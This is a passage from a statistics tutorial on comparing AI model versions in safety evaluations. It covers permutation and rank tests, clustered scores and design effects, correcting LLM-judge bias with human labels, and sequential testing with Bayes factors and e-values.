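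The m-test should have the same weakness, because it counts unequal spread as a difference. This is an inference from its formula, since Berkes and Fiser simulated its cut-offs and power with normal data only. In the earlier example with equal means and ten scores per version, it found a difference when the standard deviations were 10 and 2.5. One score about 31 points from the other nine would raise a version's standard deviation from 2.5 to 10. If each score had a 5% chance of being such an outlier, exactly one version would have at least one outlier in 48% of comparisons. The m-test could therefore raise a false alarm in nearly half of comparisons between identical versions.

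Berkes and Fiser suggest that adding alternative hypotheses could improve the test's power when the data are not normal. The evaluator also has to change the null model or the calibration method to control false alarms, because these arise when both versions have the same heavy-tailed distribution.

### Permutation calibration

An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the scores can calibrate a Bayes factor on the scores themselves. The steps are:

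1. Compute the Bayes factor for the real data.
2. Recompute it for every way of flipping the signs of the paired differences or, if the versions had separate tasks, for every way of exchanging the system labels while keeping the group sizes.
3. Calculate the share of these Bayes factors, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

In the example with the outlier, the observed Bayes factor of 0.83 is among the ten largest of the 256. The next largest value is 0.79, which four patterns produce. Including them would raise the error rate to 14/256, or 5.5%, so the cut-off for this data set lies between 0.79 and 0.83 instead of at 2.48. As in Lindley's paradox, the result is significant even though the Bayes factor is below 1 and slightly favours the null hypothesis.

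The gain over the normal cut-off in this example comes from the calibration alone. Flipping the signs of the differences doesn't change the sum of their squares, so $t^2$ and the closed-form Bayes factor both increase with the square of the mean difference. A sign-flip test therefore gives the same p-value whether it uses the mean, $t$ or the Bayes factor, for any prior width as long as the prior is centred on zero. The choice of statistic matters only for Bayes factors that use other features of the scores, such as the m-test or a model with heavier tails.

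The number of permutations grows quickly. Ten scores per version allow 184,756 ways to assign the labels, and twenty pairs allow about a million sign patterns. If the Bayes factor is slow to compute, the evaluator can draw 9,999 permutations at random and rank the real result among them. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) used sign flips to compare agent costs on 40 tasks. It first averaged three runs of each task, so that each task contributed one difference, and then corrected its p-values for eight comparisons.

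The method replaces the assumption of normality with a weaker one. For paired tasks, the differences must be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Pinelis, following Bradley Efron, notes in *Student's t-test without symmetry conditions* that a symmetric variable is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its absolute value. Symmetry holds if the two versions are interchangeable on each task. It fails for the version that gained 3 points on most tasks and lost 57 on a few, so sign flips do not correct that error. When the two versions are tested on separate tasks, the null hypothesis must be that their score distributions are identical, not just their means. The scores must also be independent, or the evaluator must permute whole groups of related scores together.

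Small samples limit how small a permutation p-value can be. With three scores per version, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping all the labels doesn't change a two-sided statistic when the groups are equal in size, so the smallest p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four scores per version, there are 70 assignments and the smallest p-value is 2/70 = 0.029. For $n$ pairs, the smallest p-value is $2/2^n$, which is 0.063 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least six pairs with nonzero differences. For pass/fail results, this is the same as the McNemar test's minimum of six discordant pairs.

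Even above these minimums, the method can have less power than the t-test. With six pairs, the result is significant only if all the differences have the same sign. If the scores are normal and the true difference is one standard deviation, the method detects the difference 35% of the time and the t-test about half the time. With three scores per version or five pairs, an evaluator who wants a two-sided 5% test must make an assumption about the distribution or collect more data.

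### Rank tests

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a permutation test that replaces the sizes of the paired differences with their ranks. In the running example, the difference of 60 has rank 8, as the difference of 9 did, so the p-value stays at 0.039. For separate tasks, the Mann–Whitney test ranks all the scores together. Its result is the same after any increasing transformation of the scores, so an evaluator comparing token costs doesn't have to decide whether to take logarithms first. If both versions had the same limit of ten turns, the test can also treat all conversations that reached the limit safely as tied. SHARP used the signed-rank test to compare models in pairs, and 87% of the pairs differed significantly after correction.

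In large samples, if the scores are symmetric and the two versions' scores differ only by a shift, the rank-based Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more tasks than the t-test when the data are normal, and at most 16% more for any shape. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, it needs only 53% as many tasks as the t-test. The best possible test for that distribution needs 50%, so even a Bayes factor with exactly the right model could improve only slightly on the Wilcoxon test. These figures do not apply to eight tasks, where one large difference in the wrong direction is enough to prevent significance in the Wilcoxon test as well.

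### Bayes factors that allow for outliers

A Bayes factor can allow for outliers by modelling the scores with a t distribution instead of a normal distribution, because the t distribution gives extreme values a higher probability. *Model-averaged Bayesian t tests* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) combines eight models for comparing separate groups, one for each combination of equal or different means, equal or different variances, and normal or heavy-tailed scores. The method gives more weight to the models that predicted the data better, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether there are outliers. In the heavy-tailed models, the prior on the degrees of freedom has a mean of three.

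Maier and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on whether asking people to judge a headline's accuracy makes them more selective about sharing false news. Welch's test on about 1,580 participants gave a p-value of 0.044. With a wide prior, the averaged Bayes factor was 0.419 using only normal models and 0.036, or 28 to 1 in favour of no difference, when heavy-tailed models were included. The original researchers had used a much narrower prior because they expected a small effect. With that prior, adding the heavy-tailed models lowered the Bayes factor from 1.70 to 0.40. Allowing for outliers weakened the evidence for a difference under both priors, but the strong support for no difference also depended on the wide prior.

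They also simulated 243 combinations of effect size, spread, tail weight, total sample size from 20 to 100, and split between the groups, with 1,000 data sets for each. With outliers and unequal variances, the normal Bayes factors tended to overstate the evidence for a difference when there was none and understate it when there was one. The full set of models usually gave a Bayes factor closer to the correct model's, and using it did little harm when there were no outliers.

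These simulations measure closeness to the correct Bayes factor rather than Type I error or power, so they do not settle whether the method, calibrated to 5%, would detect more differences than a t-test or a Wilcoxon test. An evaluator can get the 5% rate by permuting the labels, and can compare the power of the three tests by simulating scores similar to those from earlier versions. *Blending the New Statistics with Mixture Modeling* (Kelter, 2019) describes another Bayesian method, by John Kruschke, that models scores as heavy-tailed. It bases the decision on an interval around zero instead of a Bayes factor, so its error rate needs a separate check.

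Maier and colleagues note that their heavy-tailed models assume symmetric outliers, and they recommend considering rank tests as well. Harm scores often violate this assumption because a response can be far more harmful than usual but cannot be better than harmless.

### When the outlier is the harm

Reducing the influence of extreme scores is useful if they are noise, but in a safety evaluation they may be the failures that matter most. Suppose a new version gains between 1 and 3 points on 19 of 20 tasks, averaging 2, but loses 60 on the last because it gives dangerous instructions. Its mean score falls by 1.1 points. If all the gains differ in size, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0007 in favour of an improvement. The new version does usually score higher, but a safety team could easily misread the result as showing that it is safer. The t-test would not show the danger either, because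 it would find no significant difference, with $t$ at about −0.4.

An evaluator worried about severe failures can define them before the comparison, count them in each version, and apply an exact test for pass/fail data. One failure in 20 will not be statistically significant, but reporting it separately keeps it from being hidden by an average or a rank. The team may reasonably block a release because of one confirmed severe failure without claiming that the rate of severe failures has risen.

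Statistics that describe the worst scores can help if the sample is large enough. With 901 prompts, SHARP's average for the worst 5% uses about 45 responses, but with 20 tasks it would use one. Ranking SHARP's 11 models by this average gives the same order as ranking them by the overall mean, except that two adjacent models swap places. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined a statistic that estimates how quickly the probability of extreme scores falls. In tests of toxic text from four open models, it added no information to simpler measures.

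Measuring very rare failures requires a different design. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that many harmful outputs are rare for a given prompt but would still occur when a model has many users. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates such probabilities in stages. The method samples prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats with a higher threshold. The probability of the final event is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so three stages that each keep one prompt in ten reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

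Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive responses. Their artificial prompts give a common standard for comparing models, but the resulting probabilities do not predict how often users would see the behaviour. The method also requires a severity score that rises gradually towards the failure. If a system shows no warning signs before it fails completely, the early stages cannot guide the search.

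## Scores that are not independent

The calculations so far treat each score, or each per-task difference, as independent. Evaluators often collect scores in groups, such as five runs of each task, ten wordings of each harmful request or a hundred attacks by one red-teamer. Scores in the same group, or cluster, tend to be similar, so forty of them can carry much less information than forty scores from different tasks.

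### Where dependence comes from

Pairing removes whatever affects both versions equally. It leaves anything that affects one version more than the other.

| Source of dependence | What pairing removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of one task | The task's general difficulty | One version's particular weakness on that task |
| Variants of one prompt | How hard the request is to refuse | One version's weakness to that request in any wording |
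| Tasks from one source | The general difficulty of that source | One version's greater skill at that kind of task |
| One attacker reusing a method | The attacker's skill | A method that works on only one version |
| One judge for all answers | The judge's general strictness | A bias towards one version's style |

Suppose that a task's general difficulty accounts for 50% of the variance in each version's scores, the version's particular response to the task for 10%, and random variation between runs for 40%. Two runs of the same version on one task then have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the variance due to general difficulty, so two differences on the same task have a correlation of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

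A correlation measured on one system therefore doesn't apply to a paired comparison. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question and found correlations between runs of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools and reasoning, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. Pairing might reduce these correlations considerably, but they can also stay very high. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* compared two ways of giving models feedback, and the correlation between paired differences on the same task reached 0.95 for one model.

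Correlations within other kinds of cluster vary as much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between coding agents' sessions in the same software repository. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) put the same questions to models under many user profiles that disclosed a disability, and reports a correlation of 0.45 between results for the same question. A paired t-test on that study's tens of thousands of response pairs would have greatly overstated the precision.

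In red-teaming, the whole campaign may be the independent unit. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial if the expert adapts each probe to the previous result. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

### The design effect

Suppose a cluster contains $k$ differences, each with variance $\sigma_D^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma_D^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the cluster's mean:

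$$\frac{k\sigma_D^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma_D^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma_D^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

Averaging over $G$ independent clusters divides this by $G$. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of the mean. Dividing the total number of differences by it gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Gk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between differences, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the true standard error is √3 = 1.73 times the one an ordinary t-test calculates. In a large sample, a nominal 5% test therefore rejects whenever the mean difference is more than 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 true standard errors from zero, which happens 26% of the time when the versions are equal. With eight tasks, the rate is about 27%.

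Each extra run per task adds less information than the one before. Eight tasks with five runs each give as much information as 40/3, or about 13, independent differences, and more runs cannot raise that number above $G/\rho$ = 16. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback*, each of 36 tasks had 13 pairs of runs. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the correlation within tasks was 0.78, so the 468 pairs gave as much information as about 45 independent pairs.

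With a fixed budget of runs, the evaluator should therefore use as many tasks as possible. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each, although both use 400 runs.

### Copying the data

A Bayes factor that assumes independence provides no protection. Suppose an evaluator copies each of the eight differences in the running example five times and analyses all forty as separate tasks. The mean is still 4 points, but $t$ rises from 2.94 to 6.93. With $\sigma=1$, $1+n\sigma^2$ = 41 and $t^2/\nu$ is still 1.231, so the closed form gives

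$$BF_{10}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{41}}\left(\frac{2.231}{1.030}\right)^{20}\approx 800{,}000.$$

The Bayes factor was 4.94 before the copying, which added no information. The t-test has the same problem, with its p-value falling from 0.022 to about 0.00000003.

Calibration also fails if the null data are simulated as independent when the real scores are not. The calibrated cut-off for forty independent differences is 1.09. An evaluator who turned eight observations into forty by copying them in this way would exceed that cut-off in 42% of comparisons between equal versions, and would exceed even the universal cut-off of 20 in 20% of them, because the null model treats the copies as independent observations.

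### Results on clustered benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues simulated a benchmark with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. They drew each group's success rate from around the AI model's overall rate, then used the group rates to draw the answers. With few questions, neither the usual confidence interval nor one with a standard error adjusted for the groups contained the true overall rate as often as it should have. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

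The experiment shows the danger of ignoring clusters, but it is weaker evidence for the Bayesian method. As in the paper's other simulations, the true rates were drawn from the same distributions that the Bayesian analysis used as priors. Those distributions also imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within clusters, which is higher than in many benchmarks. The cluster-adjusted interval used a multiplier of 1.96, which is too small when there are few clusters. The simulation also tested intervals for only one model's success rate, so it does not show that a Bayes factor would detect more differences between two models.

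Kotawala applied the design effect to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. He called a gap between two neighbouring models unresolved if a paired test would need more questions than the benchmark has to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he treated each subject as a cluster.

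Even a small correlation matters in such large clusters. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 percentage points, and the correlation of their paired differences within subjects was only 0.036. But with an average of 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the evaluator defines a cluster. Splitting each subject in half gave five, grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine, and random groups gave four, as expected. When Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects, the count was five or six in 99.9% of resamples, but this doesn't show which definition is right.

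The choice of cluster should depend on how the evaluator obtained the tasks and what the conclusion covers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to adjust for clusters. If the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, another selection could have given a different result, so the subject is the right cluster. If the evaluator cares only about those 14, the differences between them are part of what the benchmark measures.

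### Averaging within tasks

The simplest remedy is to average all the runs of each task and analyse one difference per task. Averaging the copied data restores the original eight differences, with $t$ = 2.94 and a Bayes factor of 4.94. If the tasks are independent and the averages are normal with equal variances, the usual cut-offs of 2.365 for $t$ and 2.48 for the Bayes factor hold exactly. The evaluator doesn't need to know $\rho$, because the spread of the averages reflects it.

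The extra runs still help. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five runs reduces the variance of each task's difference by 40%. If the true difference is one standard deviation of the single-run differences, the power of the eight-task test rises from 68% to 88%. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 93%, because the result would still depend on which eight tasks are in the set.

An evaluator can make a narrower claim by holding the tasks fixed. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 26 engineering tasks. Resampling only the runs gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for one agent's mean score. This interval reflects only random variation between runs on those tasks. To account for the choice of tasks, the paper also resampled the tasks and then the runs within each.

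With few clusters, averaging leaves few values for estimating the variance. If two red-teamers each attack both versions fifty times, the evaluator has two independent differences, and the cut-off for $t$ is 12.7. A third red-teamer lowers it to 4.3.

Averaging over one kind of cluster can also hide another. Schad, Nicenboim and Vasishth (2022), in *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models*, simulated psychology experiments in which every participant saw the same items, such as words or pictures. When the size of the effect varied between items, Bayes factors based on the participants' averages were too large. The same could happen if ten red-teamers all used the same twenty prompts. Averaging by red-teamer would give ten values, but an unusual prompt would affect all ten.

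### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error keeps the individual differences but adds up their deviations from the overall mean within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2},$$

where $N$ is the total number of differences. Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, so positive dependence within clusters increases the standard error. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, the clustered standard error of one model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the strength of the dependence and the size of the clusters.

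The method is convenient when clusters differ in size, but it needs many clusters. For the copied data, the formula gives a standard error of 1.27 and a ratio of 3.14, slightly higher than the correct $t$ of 2.94. Comparing this ratio with 1.96 makes the error much worse. With normal data and clusters of equal size, the false alarm rate of this test is 11% with eight clusters and 15% with five. *GYROval* reports rates of 8–12% with 11 to 20 clusters and says the usual minimum is about 50 clusters. With $G$ clusters of equal size, multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$ and using the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom fixes the problem, but the test is then identical to a t-test on the cluster averages.

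One large cluster can make a test unreliable even when there are many others. *LUCID* (2026), which applies clustered standard errors to the reasoning steps of language models, assumes that no single problem dominates. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated 50 clusters of very unequal size and found that some common methods rejected the null hypothesis far too often or too rarely. Jackknife methods, which recompute the result with each cluster left out in turn, performed much better.

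### Flipping whole clusters

A sign-flip test can allow for dependence by flipping all the differences in a cluster together. The copied data then have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns instead of 2⁴⁰, and the p-value is 0.039, the same as before the copying. The test requires the clusters to be independent and each cluster's set of differences to be as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed.

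Using the inflated Bayes factor as the test statistic gives the same p-value. The calibration corrects the false-alarm rate, but the figure of 800,000 is still meaningless as a measure of evidence.

When scores are clustered, a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six clusters rather than six differences, however many runs each cluster contains. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* had six tasks in each of six ranges of file size, so the smallest possible p-value within one range was 0.031, or 0.19 after correction for testing all six ranges. The study therefore based its conclusions on all 36 tasks or on groups of 18.

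### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes the dependence explicitly. For run $j$ of task $i$, a simple version is

$$D_{ij}=\delta+u_i+e_{ij},\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),\quad e_{ij}\sim N(0,\omega^2),$$

where $u_i$ is the amount by which the true difference on task $i$ departs from the average $\delta$, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of the run. The correlation between runs is $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2)$. The Bayes factor compares $\delta=0$ with a prior on $\delta$, and both hypotheses include the task effects $u_i$. If the null hypothesis left them out, the Bayes factor could count variation between tasks as evidence of an average difference.

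When every task has the same number of runs and the scores are close to normal, the task averages contain nearly all the information about $\delta$, so this model adds little. It is more useful when the number of runs varies between tasks, when scores are pass/fail, or when there are several levels of grouping, such as runs within prompts within templates.

The model has to let the difference between versions vary from cluster to cluster. Mandujano Reyes gives each subject and each question its own difficulty level, shared by all the systems. The question levels capture the benefit of pairing, but both sets of levels cancel when the model compares two systems. To represent a version that improved in chemistry and got worse in law, the evaluator must add a separate effect for each combination of system and subject.

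The evaluator can simulate the cut-off as before, but the simulated data must have the same clusters and numbers of runs as the real evaluation. Setting $\delta=0$ while keeping the task effects $u_i$ represents two versions that are equal on average but still differ on individual tasks. The cut-off can depend on $\tau$ and $\omega$, so the evaluator should try several plausible values of both, ideally from earlier comparisons, and use the highest cut-off.

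Comparing hierarchical models on every simulated data set can take a long time. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) trains a neural network to approximate these comparisons. In two simulation studies, the network was as accurate as bridge sampling, the standard method.

The software also needs checking. Schad and colleagues simulated data sets in which each hypothesis was true half the time, then used each Bayes factor to calculate the probability of a difference. These probabilities should average 50%. They usually did when the model included every source of variation, but one complex design still gave biased results, possibly because of limits in bridge sampling. This check tests whether the Bayes factor is accurate on average over the priors, so the evaluator still has to calibrate the cut-off.

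With few clusters, the data provide little information about $\tau$, so its prior can determine the result. Even if an evaluator knew the true difference on each of eight tasks, a 95% interval for $\tau$ would extend from 34% below the estimate to about twice the estimate. Standard software can also fail to detect clustering. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a hierarchical model to weakly clustered pass/fail data, the program estimated the variance between clusters as zero, which silently turned the model into one for independent data.

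### Assuming the wrong correlation

An evaluator with only summary figures may have to assume a value of $\rho$ and use the design effect to correct the standard error. The table gives the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test in a large sample with five runs per task and a true correlation of 0.5.

| Assumed correlation | Assumed design effect | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 26% |
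| 0.2 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1% |

Assuming a correlation of 1 is always safe if each task has the same number of runs, but it wastes power. Small errors in the assumed correlation matter more in larger clusters. With 25 prompts from each template, assuming a correlation of 0.05 when the true value is 0.1 raises the false-alarm rate to 11%. A cut-off simulated from a hierarchical model can also produce too many false alarms if the value of $\tau$ is too small.

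The design effect is only a rough guide for rare failures, as Kaur points out. A system that fails on 3% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing a hundred independent ones. If the hundred prompts instead come from ten templates with ten variants each, and scores within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect reduces the effective sample size to 18. That gives an estimated 57% chance of a clean record. A beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, gives 41%. Under both estimates, a clean record is much weaker evidence than it would be with a hundred independent prompts.

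Kaur also gives an example of a published result with an unclear unit of analysis. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that 4 prompts drew a harmful response, a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

### Errors that every score shares

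Averaging, clustering and permutation all measure how much the scores vary from one task to another, so they can't detect an error that affects every task in the same direction. Suppose two versions are equally safe, but an AI judge favours long answers and the new version writes longer ones. If this bias shifts the mean difference by a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences, a nominal 5% test finds a false improvement about half the time with 100 tasks and 98% of the time with 400. The calibrated Bayes factor has the same problem, because the simulated null data do not include the bias.

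Having the same judge rate an item repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item in a benchmark ten times. Depending on the model and the prompt, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

An LLM judge that agrees closely with human raters can still cause too many false alarms. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges and ran standard tests on their scores. On rating scales, for several common measures of agreement, the false-alarm rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". It returned to the nominal level only when agreement exceeded 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so the test detects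 even a small bias. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced the false-alarm rate, but the rate stayed above the nominal level.

The remedy is to have people score a random subset of the tasks and use their scores to estimate the judge's bias. If $J_i$ is the difference between versions according to the judge on task $i$, and $H_i$ is the difference according to human raters on $m$ of the $n$ tasks, the simplest corrected estimate is

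$$\hat\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i+\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{labelled}}(H_i-J_i).$$

Suppose the judge's scores show an average gain of 6 points over 200 tasks, but on 40 randomly chosen tasks the gain in human scores is, on average, 5 points lower than the gain in the judge's scores. The corrected gain is 1 point, and its standard error must include the uncertainty from both averages. This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly.

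In Arawjo's simulations, corrected versions of nine common tests kept the false-alarm rate close to 5% when the labelled tasks were a random sample. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones is 0.4, adding the judge's scores is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, or about 60 instead of 40. Arawjo's software requires at least 50 tasks and 15 human labels for this correction, and cannot yet combine it with repeated runs. An evaluator with only twenty tasks should therefore have people score all the answers, without telling them which version produced each one.

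## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

Results usually arrive one at a time. If the first few all favour one version, the evaluator will want to stop and save the remaining budget. If the planned trials end just short of significance, the evaluator will want to run a few more. Either choice invalidates the error rates calculated so far, which assume that the number of trials did not depend on the results.

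### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

If an evaluator runs a 5% t-test after each batch of tasks and stops at the first significant result, the overall false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. Each look has a 5% rate by itself, and a comparison that is not significant at one look may be significant at another. The rates do not simply add up, because the looks share data. In large samples with equally spaced looks, the overall rate is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

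For paired red-team trials, the Type I error rates can be calculated exactly. An exact McNemar test run once, after 20 discordant pairs, has a rate of 4.1%. If the evaluator instead runs it after every discordant pair, up to the twentieth, the rate rises to 10.7%.

A Bayes factor cut-off calibrated for one final look gives too many false alarms if the evaluator checks it after every pair. With 20 discordant pairs and a uniform prior, a cut-off of 3 has the same 4.1% false-alarm rate as the McNemar test when applied once at the end, but 21% when applied after every pair. Most of these false alarms come very early. If the first four pairs all favour the same version, the Bayes factor is already 3.2, and this happens one time in eight when the versions are equally good. The calibrated cut-offs for continuous scores have the same weakness, because the cut-off for twenty tasks was 1.56, but an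 evaluator stopping after five would need 2.98.

Repeatedly checking a posterior probability also raises the false alarm rate. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data and a one-sided Type I error target of 2.5%. Repeated p-value tests gave false alarms 13–15% of the time, as did repeatedly checking whether the treatment had a 97.5% posterior probability of being better.

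### Ville's inequality

A cut-off of 1/α, which is needlessly strict for one look, holds for any number of looks. Let $B_n$ be the Bayes factor after $n$ trials, with $B_0=1$. Each new result $y$ multiplies it by a ratio of predictions:

$$B_{n+1}=B_n\cdot\frac{f_1(y\mid\text{past})}{f_0(y\mid\text{past})}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, this ratio averages 1, for the same reason that a Bayes factor does at a single look. The expected next value of the Bayes factor is therefore its current value, whatever has happened so far. For example, the Bayes factor is 9.14 after six discordant pairs in the same direction. A seventh in that direction raises it to 16, one in the other direction lowers it to 2.29, and the average of 16 and 2.29 is 9.14.

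Now suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 1/α, or after $N$ trials if it never does. Let $B_\tau$ be its value at that point. Stopping freezes the Bayes factor, and every step before that leaves its average unchanged, so the average of $B_\tau$ is still 1. Since $B_\tau$ is at least 1/α whenever the evaluator declares a difference, Markov's inequality gives

$$1=E_0[B_\tau]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,P_0\big(B_n\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }n\le N\big),$$

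and the probability on the right is at most α. Since this is true for every $N$, it remains true without a limit on the number of trials. Jean Ville published the general result in 1939.

The proof needs only a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average under the null. Statisticians call a nonnegative statistic whose average under the null is at most 1 an e-value, and a running series that keeps this property at every stopping time an e-process. Sokolova and Sokolov explain e-processes as betting. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of the current stake on each pair of trials:

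$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda D_i),$$

where $D_i$ is 1 if only the old version fails, −1 if only the new one fails, and 0 otherwise. If the versions are equally safe, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. The Bayes factor for discordant pairs is the average of such gambles, with $\lambda$ spread evenly between −1 and 1.

### Which Bayes factors qualify

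The evaluator has to fix the prior before the first trial, which rules out the m-test because its priors depend on the data. Each trial also has to be independent of the earlier ones under the null, so five runs of one prompt count as one step.

The guarantee is harder to secure when the null hypothesis contains an unknown quantity, called a nuisance parameter. As with a single look, the guarantee may then hold only on average over that quantity's prior. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that, for this reason, most Bayes factors are not e-values.

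The Bayes factor for two separate failure rates is an example. With six attempts per system and uniform priors, its average under the null is 1.5 if both systems fail half the time and about 0.27 if they almost never fail. The average is 1 only when taken over all shared rates. The evaluator can avoid the problem by pairing the attempts in the order they arrive and using only the discordant pairs. When the two failure rates are equal, a discordant pair is equally likely to favor either system, whatever the shared rate.

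In the Bayesian t-test with the usual vague prior, the unknown standard deviation does not affect how the Bayes factor behaves under the null. *Safe Testing* (2019) shows that an evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the Bayes factor exceeds 20 and keep the Type I error rate at or below 5%. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about Jeffreys's t-test, but stresses that other Bayes factors do not share this property.

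*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds the restriction that the stopping rule must not depend on the units of the scores. The theorems cover "stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20" but not "stop when the sum of the squared scores reaches 20". An evaluator who stops only at the cut-off or at the end of a fixed budget meets this condition.

### Eight pairs instead of six

Suppose every discordant pair goes against the old version. The Bayes factor is 9.1 after six pairs, 16 after seven and 28.4 after eight, so a sequential test with a cut-off of 20 stops at eight. An exact McNemar test planned for six discordant pairs would already be significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

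In return for the two extra pairs, the sequential test lets the evaluator continue after a setback. If one of the six pairs goes the other way, the planned test fails, and the evaluator cannot add pairs and test again without raising the false-alarm rate. In the sequential test, the Bayes factor is 1.5 at 5–1, and it passes 20 if the count reaches 11–1.

In the betting version, a gambler starts with one dollar, puts half on each direction, and bets all of each half on every pair. Six pairs in the same direction leave the gambler with 32 dollars, more than the 20 needed to stop, but one pair in each direction leaves nothing to bet. Smaller bets leave some money after a loss but grow it more slowly. With a fraction of 0.25, the setting in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), a simple one-sided bet needs 14 favorable pairs in a row to reach 20 dollars.

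The next table compares four tests that use at most 20 discordant pairs, assuming that the old version fails in 75% or 90% of discordant pairs. The values are exact, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Test | Type I error rate | Power at 75% | Average pairs at 75% | Power at 90% | Average pairs at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, once at 20 | 4.1% | 62% | 20 | 99% | 20 |
| McNemar, also stopping at 10–0 | 4.2% | 62% | 19.4 | 99% | 16.5 |
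| Bayes factor of 10, every pair | 3.7% | 49% | 16.5 | 97% | 10.5 |
| Bayes factor of 20, every pair | 1.5% | 32% | 17.8 | 90% | 12.2 |

With a cut-off of 20, the chance of a false alarm within the first twenty pairs is less than a third of the allowed 5%, because the cut-off also guards against false alarms after the twentieth pair. An evaluator who is certain to stop by then can calibrate the cut-off for the whole sequence of looks and lower it to 10, which increases power and reduces the average number of pairs needed. The resulting rule is to stop at 7–0, 10–1, 12–2, 14–3 or 16–4, which doesn't require computing a Bayes factor.

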